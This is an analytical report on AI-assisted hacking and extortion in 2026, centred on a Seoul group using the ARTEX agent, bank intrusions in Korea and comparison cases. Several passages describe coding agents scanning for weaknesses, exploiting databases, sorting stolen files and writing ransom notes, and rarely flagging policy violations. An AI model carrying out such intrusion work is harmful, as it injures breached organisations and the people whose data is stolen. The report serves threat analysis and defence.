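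The targets may also have become easier to attack, for instance if someone published a flaw in software that many small firms use. National figures allow a rough check. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 사이버 침해사고 31% 급증…"AI로 대규모 사이버 공격 가능"*, cites a Science Ministry document that lists 1,830 security incidents in South Korea by the end of August 2026 and 2,587 by the end of October. The monthly average rose about 65%, from about 229 up to August to 379 in September and October. Even if easier targets caused all of that increase, they would explain only a small part of A's increase. However, other attackers' use of AI may have driven some of the national rise, and most of A's victims had not reported anything.

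The count of 60 AI-assisted break-ins presumably rests, like the count of records, on forensic data and A's own statements. Police may also have sorted the break-ins by date, since none of the reports mentions a break-in without AI during those weeks. In that case, the 60 could include some that A did mostly with his old scanner. His statements may not be reliable on this point either, because a suspect might exaggerate AI's role to seem less of an expert.

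The ratio could also understate the difference between using AI and not using it. 박's phrase "in earnest" suggests that A may have made some use of generative AI before late August, in which case the earlier rate already includes some help from AI.

AI probably still caused a large part of the rise. A's pace increased far more than the national count did, and he changed his tools at about the same time. The way agents work also makes a large speed-up plausible. But there is no good way to calculate the size of AI's effect from this evidence. "Sixteen times faster" compares A's two phases and should not be quoted as the effect of AI.

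### The records

The result is less certain when counting stolen records instead of organisations. The 39 insurance sellers, funeral-plan firms, golf courses and academies in the police count account for 6.84 million of the 8.2 million records, or 83%. On average, each insurance seller lost over a million records, each golf course about 57,000, and each of the 50 or so remaining organisations about 27,000.

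None of the reports says in which phase A broke into any of these firms. The six that sell insurance or funeral plans lost 4.65 million records together, enough for their timing to change any estimate of AI's effect. If A broke into all six before the AI phase, he took more than half of the records without heavy use of AI, and the number he took per day rose at most about sixfold afterwards. If he broke into all six during the AI phase, it rose at least elevenfold, give or take rounding. The headline figure of 8.2 million is therefore very little help in judging what AI contributed.

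The case that police have sent to prosecutors is also much smaller than the headline figures. 박 and 최 both report that it covers 15 organisations and about 900,000 records, 11% of the total. Some of the 15 must belong to the earlier phase, because the first complaint came in June. So more than 45 of the 60 organisations in the AI phase, over three quarters, had not reported a break-in. The police account of most of the break-ins behind the claim about pace therefore can't yet be compared with a victim's account.

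### The money

The group demanded 360 million won and received 300,000, or 0.08% of what it demanded. One organisation in 38 (2.6%) paid. The group made an average of about 3,300 won (roughly $2.50) from each of the 90 or so break-ins.

These figures are consistent with the claim that A broke into systems faster, but they suggest that breaking in was not what limited the group's income. In the first phase, A had some 30 victims over about a year, and the group earned at most 300,000 won from them. If the group had no effective way of making victims pay, doubling their number did little to increase its income.

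By the end of September police had also caught five of the six accomplices, which may explain why only 38 organisations received demands. The arrests are a weaker explanation for why 37 of the 38 did not pay, unless the callers disappeared before they could follow up.

Refusal is probably the main reason. The switch to indiscriminate attacks may have made matters worse, because the organisations that are easiest to break into don't necessarily have the most to lose from a leak.

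Police are still looking for hidden payments, which could change this. If five more of the 38 organisations had each paid the average demand of about 9.5 million won, the takings would rise to about 48 million won, and about one in six organisations would have paid. That would still be a modest return for 13 months' work by seven people, but the extortion would not have been a complete failure. The published figures don't divide the demands or the one payment between the two phases, so they don't show whether the rate of either changed.

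### Whether A counts as a novice

The second police claim is about who can become a cybercriminal, and news reports extended it considerably. 유 writes in a Segye Ilbo headline that "anyone can hack" has become reality. 박 writes that observers see the case as proof that anyone can hack with AI. Hankyoreh's *AI 해킹, 일상까지 침범…‘쪽문 보안 강화’ 시급* (2026) describes how AI agents are lowering the technical barrier, then mentions that the group's leader had no IT degree.

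A's missing degree is weak evidence for this. He had spent three years doing practice attacks for a security company, and Antipov says the skills A gained there were later useful in the crimes. His job title doesn't show how good he was, since some junior testers mainly run scanners and write up the results, and A's early reliance on a scanner would fit that kind of job. But even if he was a tester of modest ability, he had far more relevant experience than "anyone" implies.

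A's record before the AI phase is stronger evidence of his ability than his employment is. By the police count, he had already broken into about 30 organisations with a scanner and his own skills. He had therefore overcome whatever barrier keeps most people out of this kind of crime almost a year before he began to use AI heavily. His case can show what AI does for someone who can already break into poorly defended systems, but not whether it would get a complete beginner into a first one.

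Experience could matter even when agents do most of the work. A former tester knows what a penetration test should look like, so he can tell when an agent has strayed from its task or reported a success that never happened, and which findings are worth pursuing. The case doesn't show whether a beginner with the same software would have done nearly as well against golf courses with old booking sites or spent six weeks collecting false alarms.

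Police could answer this objection by pointing out that their statement is narrower than the headlines. They said that large-scale hacking no longer takes a professional group, which is a claim about the number of people needed, and a former tester working alone is a good example of that. Antipov's paraphrase adds a claim about skill, that such attacks used to require much more experience, but A's career does little to support it.

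The arithmetic gives the police reply some support. Matching the rate of the AI phase would have taken 16 or 17 people with A's earlier output. If he was working part-time in the first phase, a few people working full-time might have been enough. Either way, police attribute far more break-ins to A alone in the AI phase than he had carried out before. The most defensible reading is that the case shows how AI changes the *quantity* of attacks, and 최 (2026), in *[AI, 보이지 않는 침입자] ① "20년 기업 경영하면서 이런 걱정 처음"⋯기업들 초비상*, a report for the news site iNews24, also treats it that way.

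Even this reading may not apply generally, since it rests on one suspect whom police caught. Police solved only 22.8% of hacking cases between 2020 and 2025, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026), so the people they catch may differ from those they don't. Beginners may be overrepresented among those caught because they leave more traces, or underrepresented because they give up before they do enough damage for anyone to investigate.

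### What data would settle it

Much of the missing information may be on A's computer, especially in the logs of his coding agent and of ARTEX, if he kept them. An agent's log can show what the operator typed, what the agent did next and when. If A typed only an address and an objective, and the agent reached the customer list without further help, the agent did most of a tester's work. If he corrected it every few minutes, he supplied the expertise and the agent mainly sped up his work. Such logs sometimes survive. Lee reports that in the bank case, the security company CrowdStrike drew on the attacker's coding-agent sessions.

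To tell whether A succeeded more often or just tried more often, investigators would need the number of attempts per target, including the organisations he never got into. They would need this for the periods before and after the switch, and the scanner's old results might supply the earlier figures. They would also need the hours A worked in each period. The times at which he gave instructions would give a rough estimate, as long as investigators could separate them from the hours in which the agents ran unattended.

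Dates for all the break-ins would show whether his pace jumped at the end of August or had been climbing since the spring. This may be the easiest gap to fill, because police already hold access logs from some victims and must have some dates to count 60 break-ins in 44 days.

A list of the flaws that A exploited would help show whether AI reduced the skill he needed. In the iNews24 report, someone in the security industry says that AI makes it easier to find and exploit old flaws that attackers had left alone because they were too difficult. If the 60 later victims had the same simple flaws as the 30 earlier ones, AI mainly saved A time. If many had flaws that he had tried and failed to exploit by hand, AI also let him do things he couldn't do before. That would be evidence that AI reduces the skill needed by a former tester, though not yet by a beginner.

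## Forensic reports on the same tool in the bank intrusions and elsewhere

The kind of logs that could settle questions about A exist for another ARTEX user. CrowdStrike found an attacker's coding-agent sessions while investigating break-ins at South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026. Two weeks later, Microsoft described a spying campaign that used the same tool. Both companies have published more about the technical work than Seoul police have, but neither compared the attackers with people working without AI.

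### The intrusions at financial companies

The intrusions came to light on 30 September. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) lists the two largest breaches in early reports as Yegaram Savings Bank, with about 40,000 people affected, and Shinhan Bank, with about 25,000. Lee gives much smaller numbers for two other large banks, with 119 customers affected at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, and also lists BNK Busan Bank among the victims.

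The attacker obtained Shinhan customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. With this data, a fraudster could phone a customer, pose as a lender and quote the customer's real loan limit. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the government's financial regulator, warned customers on 6 October about phishing and loan scams. Three days later, The Straits Times quoted an analyst at the credit-rating agency Fitch as saying the breaches had not yet caused material financial losses.

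The attacker got in through side systems. At one bank it was a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another it was a mobile system for staff. This may be why some banks with millions of customers lost data on only about a hundred of them.

The number of firms in news reports rose during October, partly because the reports counted different things. On 5 October, Park (2026) reported seven firms and more than 67,000 people in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. A day later, Smalley reported at least 68,000 people, also at seven firms. The figures for Yegaram, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana add up to about 65,200, which leaves roughly 3,000 people for the other three firms.

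The nine banks in reports from 9 October had disclosed an attack or been named as targets by local media, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story. Some of those attacks may have failed. Jhoo's *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (2026), from the same day, still put the number of firms with confirmed leaks at seven.

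Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that by 22 October financial regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 companies and put the number of people affected at roughly 100,000. The number of companies had more than doubled in about two weeks, but the number of people had risen by only about half. If the early figures were right, the nine additional companies lost the data of about 3,600 people each on average. The regulators were counting incidents, so one attacker did not necessarily break into all 16 companies.

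### What CrowdStrike found on the attacker's servers

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, is the main source on how the attacker worked. According to Coker, CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one network address. The server there was running ARTEX, and anyone on the internet could open one of its folders. The folder contained instructions in Chinese for a coding agent on carrying out penetration tests. These instructions mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong.

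CrowdStrike thinks the Hong Kong server was the attacker's main one. Other open folders there held records of coding-agent sessions, ARTEX's settings, and notes the agent had saved for later.

The attacker used ARTEX, connected mainly to DeepSeek's v4.1-flash model, to find weaknesses and get into particular services. In separate sessions, the attacker ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Grok 4.6 from the American company xAI. Because Claude Code can run on other companies' models, Anthropic's own model may not have answered all the requests for help that several reports describe the attacker making to "Claude". The campaign used products from at least four AI companies, each of which could have seen at most part of it.

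CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The session records include questions about where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups deal in it. CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" in this assessment, which in intelligence work usually means the evidence is plausible but too weakly corroborated for a firm conclusion. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) quotes the company as basing its assessment on the Chinese tool and the Chinese-language prompts.

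The prompts are the better evidence because people usually write to an agent in a language they know well. Anyone could download ARTEX, and someone could have copied the penetration-testing instructions from elsewhere.

### The clues to the attacker's identity

Headlines about a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong come from a single coding-agent session, in which the attacker asked for help writing a résumé. The attacker gave an age of 26 and a university and home in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19.

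CrowdStrike checked the résumé against other traces. 서 (2026) reports in *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서* that the Telegram account name on it also appeared in a session about weaknesses in an online marketplace for digital gifts, and in signs of an attack on a Chinese payment platform. The match suggests that whoever used the account name was involved in hacking, but it doesn't show that the age, university or home address was genuine.

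A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect* that CrowdStrike could not firmly tie the personal details to the attacker.

Network addresses are even less help. Smalley reports that financial authorities had found 33 of them by 6 October, in at least 12 countries. Two days later police put the number at 28 and said most were used to hide the attacker's real traces. One person can route traffic through dozens of machines, so this could have been a single attacker, but police said at the time that an organised group was also possible.

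### Whether the bank attacker needed AI

In its written report, CrowdStrike claims only that AI tools can help a financially motivated attacker carry out several intrusions in a short time. Adam Meyers, who oversees the team that investigated, went further in interviews. When Moon asked him what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." The Straits Times also reports that CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI.

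Meyers's account bears on the claim about beginners more directly than anything police have published about A. He says AI found weaknesses in websites and exploited the way they query their databases, work that used to take specialist skills. If he is right, AI did more than speed up a person who could already break into systems.

The session records are good evidence of what the software did and in what order, but weaker evidence of what the attacker could have done alone, because experts also hand work to agents to save time. Meyers may have judged the attacker's skill from the wording of the prompts, since beginners tend to ask basic questions and accept poor answers. That would be a reasonable method, but it depends on the judgment of whoever reads the prompts.

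Some of the published clues complicate his assessment. The attacker wanted the résumé to describe a security researcher with penetration test results, and the same account name appeared in two other hacking projects. The attacker may have had some practice, although people exaggerate on résumés and AI may have done the earlier work too. The open folders suggest inexperience, but skilled criminals also make careless mistakes.

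Unlike with A, there is no published record of the bank attacker's work before AI to compare with the later work.

 

Meyers also blames the victims' security, telling Moon that AI gave the attacker the ability but that poor maintenance of the systems allowed the attack to succeed. The attacker might have failed against well-maintained systems, even with the same tools.

### Microsoft's report on a state-aligned group

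On 21 October Microsoft described a much larger campaign in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). It attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese government. The group had broken into ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Criminals and spies value such suppliers because one break-in can give access to many customers.

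*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had been breaking into organisations' cloud systems since September. Its victims included government bodies and companies in defence, finance, energy and other industries. In several cases it gained privileged (administrator-level) access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Most of its attempts failed.

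The attacks reached more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a cloud service, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes both figures from Microsoft. The rate is weak evidence of AI use, because simple programs have long been able to try passwords at high speed. The three-hour figure is more informative, because getting from a first attempt to an administrator's powers takes several different steps, and someone or something has to choose each one.

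Even so, Microsoft's figures don't show how long the same group would have needed without ARTEX. "Several cases" may also be the fastest ones.

Microsoft runs the cloud service that the group attacked, so it can compare sign-ins across many customers and see the order of events in each break-in. This gives it a wider view than CrowdStrike's, but an attacker's own session records show more of what they typed. Attributing an attack to a state is a judgment based on patterns of behaviour. The head of ConnectWise cautiously wrote that "it appears" a group aligned with the Chinese state was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026).

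Microsoft followed up twice in November. Its *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a second group, Storm-3358, which began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October to make money. The tool and motive match those of the Korean bank attacker, but they are too common to show that Storm-3358 is that attacker.

On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool "to accelerate their existing workflows". One is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies blame for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies. Those breaches became known in 2024, well before ARTEX existed. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) adds that North Korean state groups were also using the tool, and that American news outlets had reported its alleged use against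 the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies.

These groups were capable attackers before they had ARTEX. Their use of it suggests that experts find it useful, which fits the view that A was already trained and became faster with the tool. It doesn't show what the tool does for beginners.

### Whether the arrested group attacked the banks

Investigators have not publicly linked the seven people in the Seoul case to the bank intrusions. 박 mentions the banks and Microsoft's report when describing A's tools, but only as examples of other uses of ARTEX.

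| | Seoul case, according to police | Bank intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Period of AI use | 31 August to about 13 October | Late September to early October |
| Tools | ARTEX and a coding agent | ARTEX and Claude Code, with several companies' models |
| Operator | A former penetration tester living in Seoul | Unidentified, probably a Chinese speaker |
| Plan for making money | Demanding payment from victims | Apparently selling the data |
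| Data taken | About 8.2 million records | Data on roughly 100,000 people |

The dates overlap and the tools are similar, so neither rules A out. But the tools are weak evidence for a link. Hundreds of servers around the world were running ARTEX by 8 October, Financial News reported, and using a coding agent alongside it is an obvious step. ARTEX had also won a Chinese contest for AI attack and defence agents in September, according to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), so many people had reason to try it.

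The differences in language and in the plan for making money count against a link, though not decisively. A could have used Chinese instructions that someone else wrote, and a thief who usually demands payment might also look for buyers.

The group's victims included three insurance sellers, which are probably not among the regulators' 16 financial companies. Police say those three firms alone lost 3.22 million records, which would be an average of over 30 for each of the 100,000 people in the regulators' count.

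Police have had access to A's computer since they searched his home. If investigators found bank customers' data, login details for the Hong Kong server or the Telegram account name from the résumé on it, that would be a real link. Seoul police announced no such finding on 26 October, and none appears to have emerged by early December.

### The government's response and the investigation

President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet on 6 October that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and he promised staff and money to limit the damage. He also said that AI lets people hack easily without specialised skills. The public had little to judge that remark by at the time. CrowdStrike published its evidence about the attacker the next day, and Meyers's assessment later supported him.

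Police began a preliminary inquiry on 1 October, five days before the formal investigation began. On 9 October they expanded their team from 28 to 43 people, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation. Jhoo reports that the police rejected criticism of a slow start and said they had secured log records soon after the first media reports.

The specialists in international cooperation may matter most, because the attacker's main server was in Hong Kong and the traffic passed through many countries. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the ministry was not familiar with the case. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that nobody had identified the attackers in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024.

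The 중수청, which English-language reports call the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, could also take over the case, since it can demand a case from police at any stage. Police said they would keep pursuing the suspects until any transfer. They do not appear to have announced an arrest in the bank case by early December 2026.

The FSC told the industry to complete a 12-point security self-assessment. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks to an audit hearing on 19 October. Committee members planned to ask them for specific commitments to spend more on security.

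### The proposal to ease network separation

South Korea's network separation rules require financial companies to keep their internal systems apart from outside networks. Regulators have been discussing since June 2026 whether to ease these rules for security work, so that companies can use outside AI services to find weaknesses faster. The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, raised the idea again after the intrusions.

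The argument for easing the rules is that the bank attacker could switch between several companies' models, while a bank that keeps its internal systems offline can't use an outside model to examine its code or watch its logs. Developers offer many of the strongest models only through their own servers. If attackers can gain administrator privileges within three hours, a bank also can't wait for someone to check the logs the next morning.

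But every new connection gives attackers another possible way in. A bank would also be sending an outside company details of its defences, and perhaps customer data. Network separation may have limited the damage, since the known break-ins were to side systems and not the core banking platforms. The published findings don't show whether the attacker tried to go further.

The intrusions are also weak evidence that network separation held the banks back, because the attacker reached the side systems from outside. The banks could have tested those systems from outside too, using AI if they wished, without connecting their internal networks to anything. Meyers told Moon that a bank that tests only its central system leaves its staff systems exposed. Lee Eog-weon conceded to parliament that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

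Banks could also run a downloadable model on their own internal networks, much as Seoul police did with their analysis system. Such a model might be weaker than the best ones online, but the bank attacker used a small, cheap model for most of the work. Some security services work only online, so internal models would not remove every reason to ease the rules, but they do make a narrow exemption for security testing easier to defend than a general loosening.

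## Other documented cases of intrusion and extortion with AI

Investigators have described several people, including A, as using an AI agent to break into many organisations. Some of the other cases are better documented than his, with records including logs of what the attacker typed and a count of failed attempts.

### One operator and many victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for data extortion. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, helped the criminal move through victims' networks, and sorted the stolen files.

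The agent also read victims' financial records to decide how much each could pay, and wrote a separate ransom note for each one. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000, while the Seoul group asked for about $7,000 on average. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report any payments or arrests.

The criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, so was probably not a complete beginner. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that a single person could now do what might have required "a team of sophisticated actors". His claim, like the Seoul police statement, is mainly about how many people an attack needs.

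A case from October 2026 is closer to A's in scale. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn, an open-source AI tool, that people were using maliciously. Their owners had left them open to the internet, so he could watch the agents work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the most prolific user, a Chinese speaker, broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The user wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the agents did almost everything else.

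This campaign began on 25 September and had been running for about three weeks when Reuters reported on it. It averaged nearly five successful break-ins a day, about three and a half times A's rate in his AI phase. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so on average four or five must have been in progress at any one time, in addition to failed attempts.

The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into roughly one in twelve. Fagerland estimated that the language models cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 for each success.

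The number of break-ins is a poor measure of the harm, however. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information, and the tractor maker Deere had no sign that they had accessed anything sensitive. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

Other attackers seem to have sped up much less. In August 2026 the security company Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, against seven companies. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that AI had made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. If A had sped up by 50%, the earlier rate of one break-in every 12 days would have become one every eight.

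The difference may come from how the attackers used the software. The extortionists used Cursor for one task after another and had to rework their instructions when commands failed, while the Cairn user could start the agents and leave them running.

### Attackers with little skill

Two reports from 2026 say more than the Seoul case does about what AI can do for people with limited training.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Its settings file can contain passwords to the network behind it, and the attacker used stolen passwords to enter such networks. Some of the devices had the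 same owner, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, victims' data and custom programs on a server that anyone could open. They rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. AI had written the plans and most of the programs, work that would normally have suggested a team of developers. But the attacker couldn't repair a failed attack or adapt when a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier target.

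Even so, the attacker copied the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backups, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files. Amazon doesn't report that the attacker encrypted any files or made any money.

The second attacker left a more detailed record. He had copied other people's installations of Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered this and gave the files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he often typed only a vague request. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data.

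The two agents flagged policy violations only ten times in those sessions, mostly when he asked how to make money from the data. The researchers found no evidence that he had profited from it. Like the bank attacker, he had asked an agent for help with his résumé. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

These logs support the claim that someone with little expertise can get into company systems, because the operator contributed so little expertise of his own. They can't show how far he would have got without AI.

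Skill still seems to affect what an attacker achieves. Talos collected many logs left behind by AI users and found that novices could produce working malicious tools but had trouble improving them. One person who understood little about programming got a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. He apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use with it, but had to keep arguing with the model to get faults fixed. Skilled users built far more capable systems with the same kind of help.

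If this pattern holds generally, a beginner with A's software might have got into some of the same organisations, but probably fewer.

### The Japanese arrests

In Japan police have arrested several teenagers who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in attacks. Each attack was on a single company.

The largest theft was from the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that a boy from Osaka allegedly took about 7.25 million sets of membership data with a program he made using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and said it was fun to find weaknesses in systems. The total is close to the Seoul group's 8.2 million records, but it came from one company rather than 90. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that police arrested a second suspect,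 aged 18, in July 2026, when the first boy's case was already before a juvenile court. The second suspect denied some of the allegations.

The Japan Times (2025) reports that in an earlier case, three boys aged 14 to 16 admitted using a program to log in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile as existing customers and order extra lines. The program used ChatGPT, and the boys had bought the passwords from someone they met on Telegram. They allegedly sold at least 2,500 of the contracts for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000) in cryptocurrency, according to VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts*.

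In an August 2025 letter to Rakuten Mobile, Japan's communications ministry confirmed that the boys' scheme involved at least 7,002 phone lines belonging to 4,609 people. Media reports gave a much larger figure, saying the boys had bought 3.3 billion logins. The ministry said the scheme worked because a customer who already had one line could order another with just a password and no proof of identity.

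In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old over the cancellation of more than 46,000 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that he found the flaw himself by studying the service's network traffic. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he had also written the code, but that it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language. ChatGPT saved him time, but he could evidently have carried out the attack without it.

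### The cases side by side

| Case | Main evidence | Victims | Time | Attacker's prior skill | Money known to have been made | Arrests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul group | Police investigation | About 90 organisations, 60 of them with AI | 44 days for the 60 | Three years as a penetration tester | About $230 | Yes |
| Claude Code extortion (Anthropic) | Activity on Anthropic's own service | 17 or more organisations | One month | Unclear, probably some | None | No |
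| Firewalls (AWS) | Attacker's open server | Owners of over 600 devices | 39 days | Low to medium | None | No |
| Copied coding agents (Help Net Security) | Over 1,000 agent sessions | At least 14 companies | Not stated | Low | None | No |
| Cairn (Claims Journal) | Attacker's open installation | Over 100 companies | About three weeks | Unclear | None | No |
| Kaikatsu Club (Jiji Press) | Police investigation | One company, 7.25 million sets of data | Not stated | Some, by his own account | None | Yes |
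| Rakuten Mobile (The Japan Times) | Police investigation and company report | One company, at least 4,609 customers | About 15 months | Unclear | About $50,000 | Yes |

The Seoul group's low income looks less unusual next to these cases. Only the Rakuten boys are known to have made a substantial sum, and they did it by selling phone contracts rather than extorting victims. But most of the other entries are based on agents' logs or attackers' files, which might not show cryptocurrency payments, so "none" is weak evidence that the attackers earned nothing.

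Experienced extortionists also use AI agents, and they ask for more money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password. The report also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim.

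Anthropic does not report that either of them received a ransom. Another attacker in the report claimed that two companies he had also extorted paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through their bug bounty programs, which reward researchers for reporting security flaws. If the claim is true, he made about 30 times as much from those rewards as the Seoul group got from its threats.

### Kimsuky

Genians, a South Korean security company, has found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky is adding AI to its established spying operation. The US Treasury placed the group under sanctions in 2023.

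In August 2026 Genians reported that a North Korean hacking group had an AI coding tool and had set up language models on its own machines, where it could process documents without sending them to an outside company. Nobody had independently verified these findings, according to Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026).

A month later, Genians analysed 13 malicious files that the group had emailed, disguised as insurance bills and similar documents. *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that some of the decoy documents named an AI coding agent as the software that had created them, so someone in the group had apparently used one to make them. Such traces show that an attacker used AI, but give no reason to think the attack depended on it.

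### Which cases become public

All these cases came to light in ways that are more likely to reveal some kinds of attacker than others. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on a private machine leaves nothing for any AI company to notice. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and its 2026 report says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases.

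Security researchers mostly find careless attackers. Amazon's attacker and the Cairn user both left their systems open to the internet, and the man with the copied agents stored his on a stranger's server. Skilled attackers probably make such mistakes less often, so the published cases may make the typical AI-assisted attacker look less competent than he is.

Police can arrest only people they can identify and reach. The Japanese suspects were teenagers living in Japan, and A lived in Seoul, while the foreign attackers in the table remain free as far as anyone has reported. No source covers beginners who gave up, and no one has counted the attackers who failed altogether, although the Cairn figures include a successful attacker's failed attempts.

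The companies and police who report these cases also have reasons to emphasize AI's role. An AI company can show that its monitoring works and that its product is powerful, although it also has reason to play down harm done with its own models. Amazon recommends several of its own security services in its report. Police can present a case as the first of its kind in their country.

Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before it reported the theft of data from Mexican government bodies in February 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. This is a reason to look for independent confirmation of the findings, though it doesn't make them false.

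Confirmation of the Mexican case is patchy. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit first described about a month of activity by an unknown user of Claude. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Gambit's fuller account in April, which extended the period to mid-February and gave totals of nine organisations and 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so in this case, too, the number of records is not the number of people.

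The state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* lists Monterrey's water utility among the victims, but ThePrint quotes the utility as saying it detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025, a period that includes only the first weeks of the campaign. The denials do not settle whether the breaches happened, because organisations often miss break-ins or prefer not to admit them.

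The Cairn case has better support. Reuters went through the attacker's records itself to identify the victims, and several of them confirmed an incident.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September 2026 that people could assume all attackers were using AI in some capacity, according to The Straits Times. If he is right, the label "AI-assisted" will soon do little to distinguish one cybercrime case from another.

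Even among reports selected in these ways, one well-documented case is enough to show that a person typing vague requests to an AI can break into 14 companies. But the cases can't show how often beginners succeed, or what share of all break-ins depend on AI.

### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

Sceptics argue that poor security explains most of these breaches, and Amazon's case supports them well. The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls' software. Rakuten's missing identity check was a similar lapse.

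Criminals also attacked weak sites in large numbers before they had AI agents, including 425 websites in the 2023 South Jeolla case. On this view, reports about AI distract from ordinary repairs that would have stopped the attacks. Amazon itself mostly recommends such repairs, and the attacker it described failed against well-protected systems.

Those who think AI matters accept most of this. Amazon's security chief told CRN, in *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, that AI was making certain types of attack available to less skilled people, who could then operate on a larger scale. Anthropic likewise says that criminals searched the internet for easy ways in before AI, but that their attacks have grown in scale and severity.

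Their argument is about cost. Suppose a golf club's membership list would bring a thief $200, but getting it takes two days of skilled work that he values at $1,000. He leaves the club alone, however bad its security is. If an AI agent can do the job for $50, he can profit from exploiting the same weaknesses in the club's systems.

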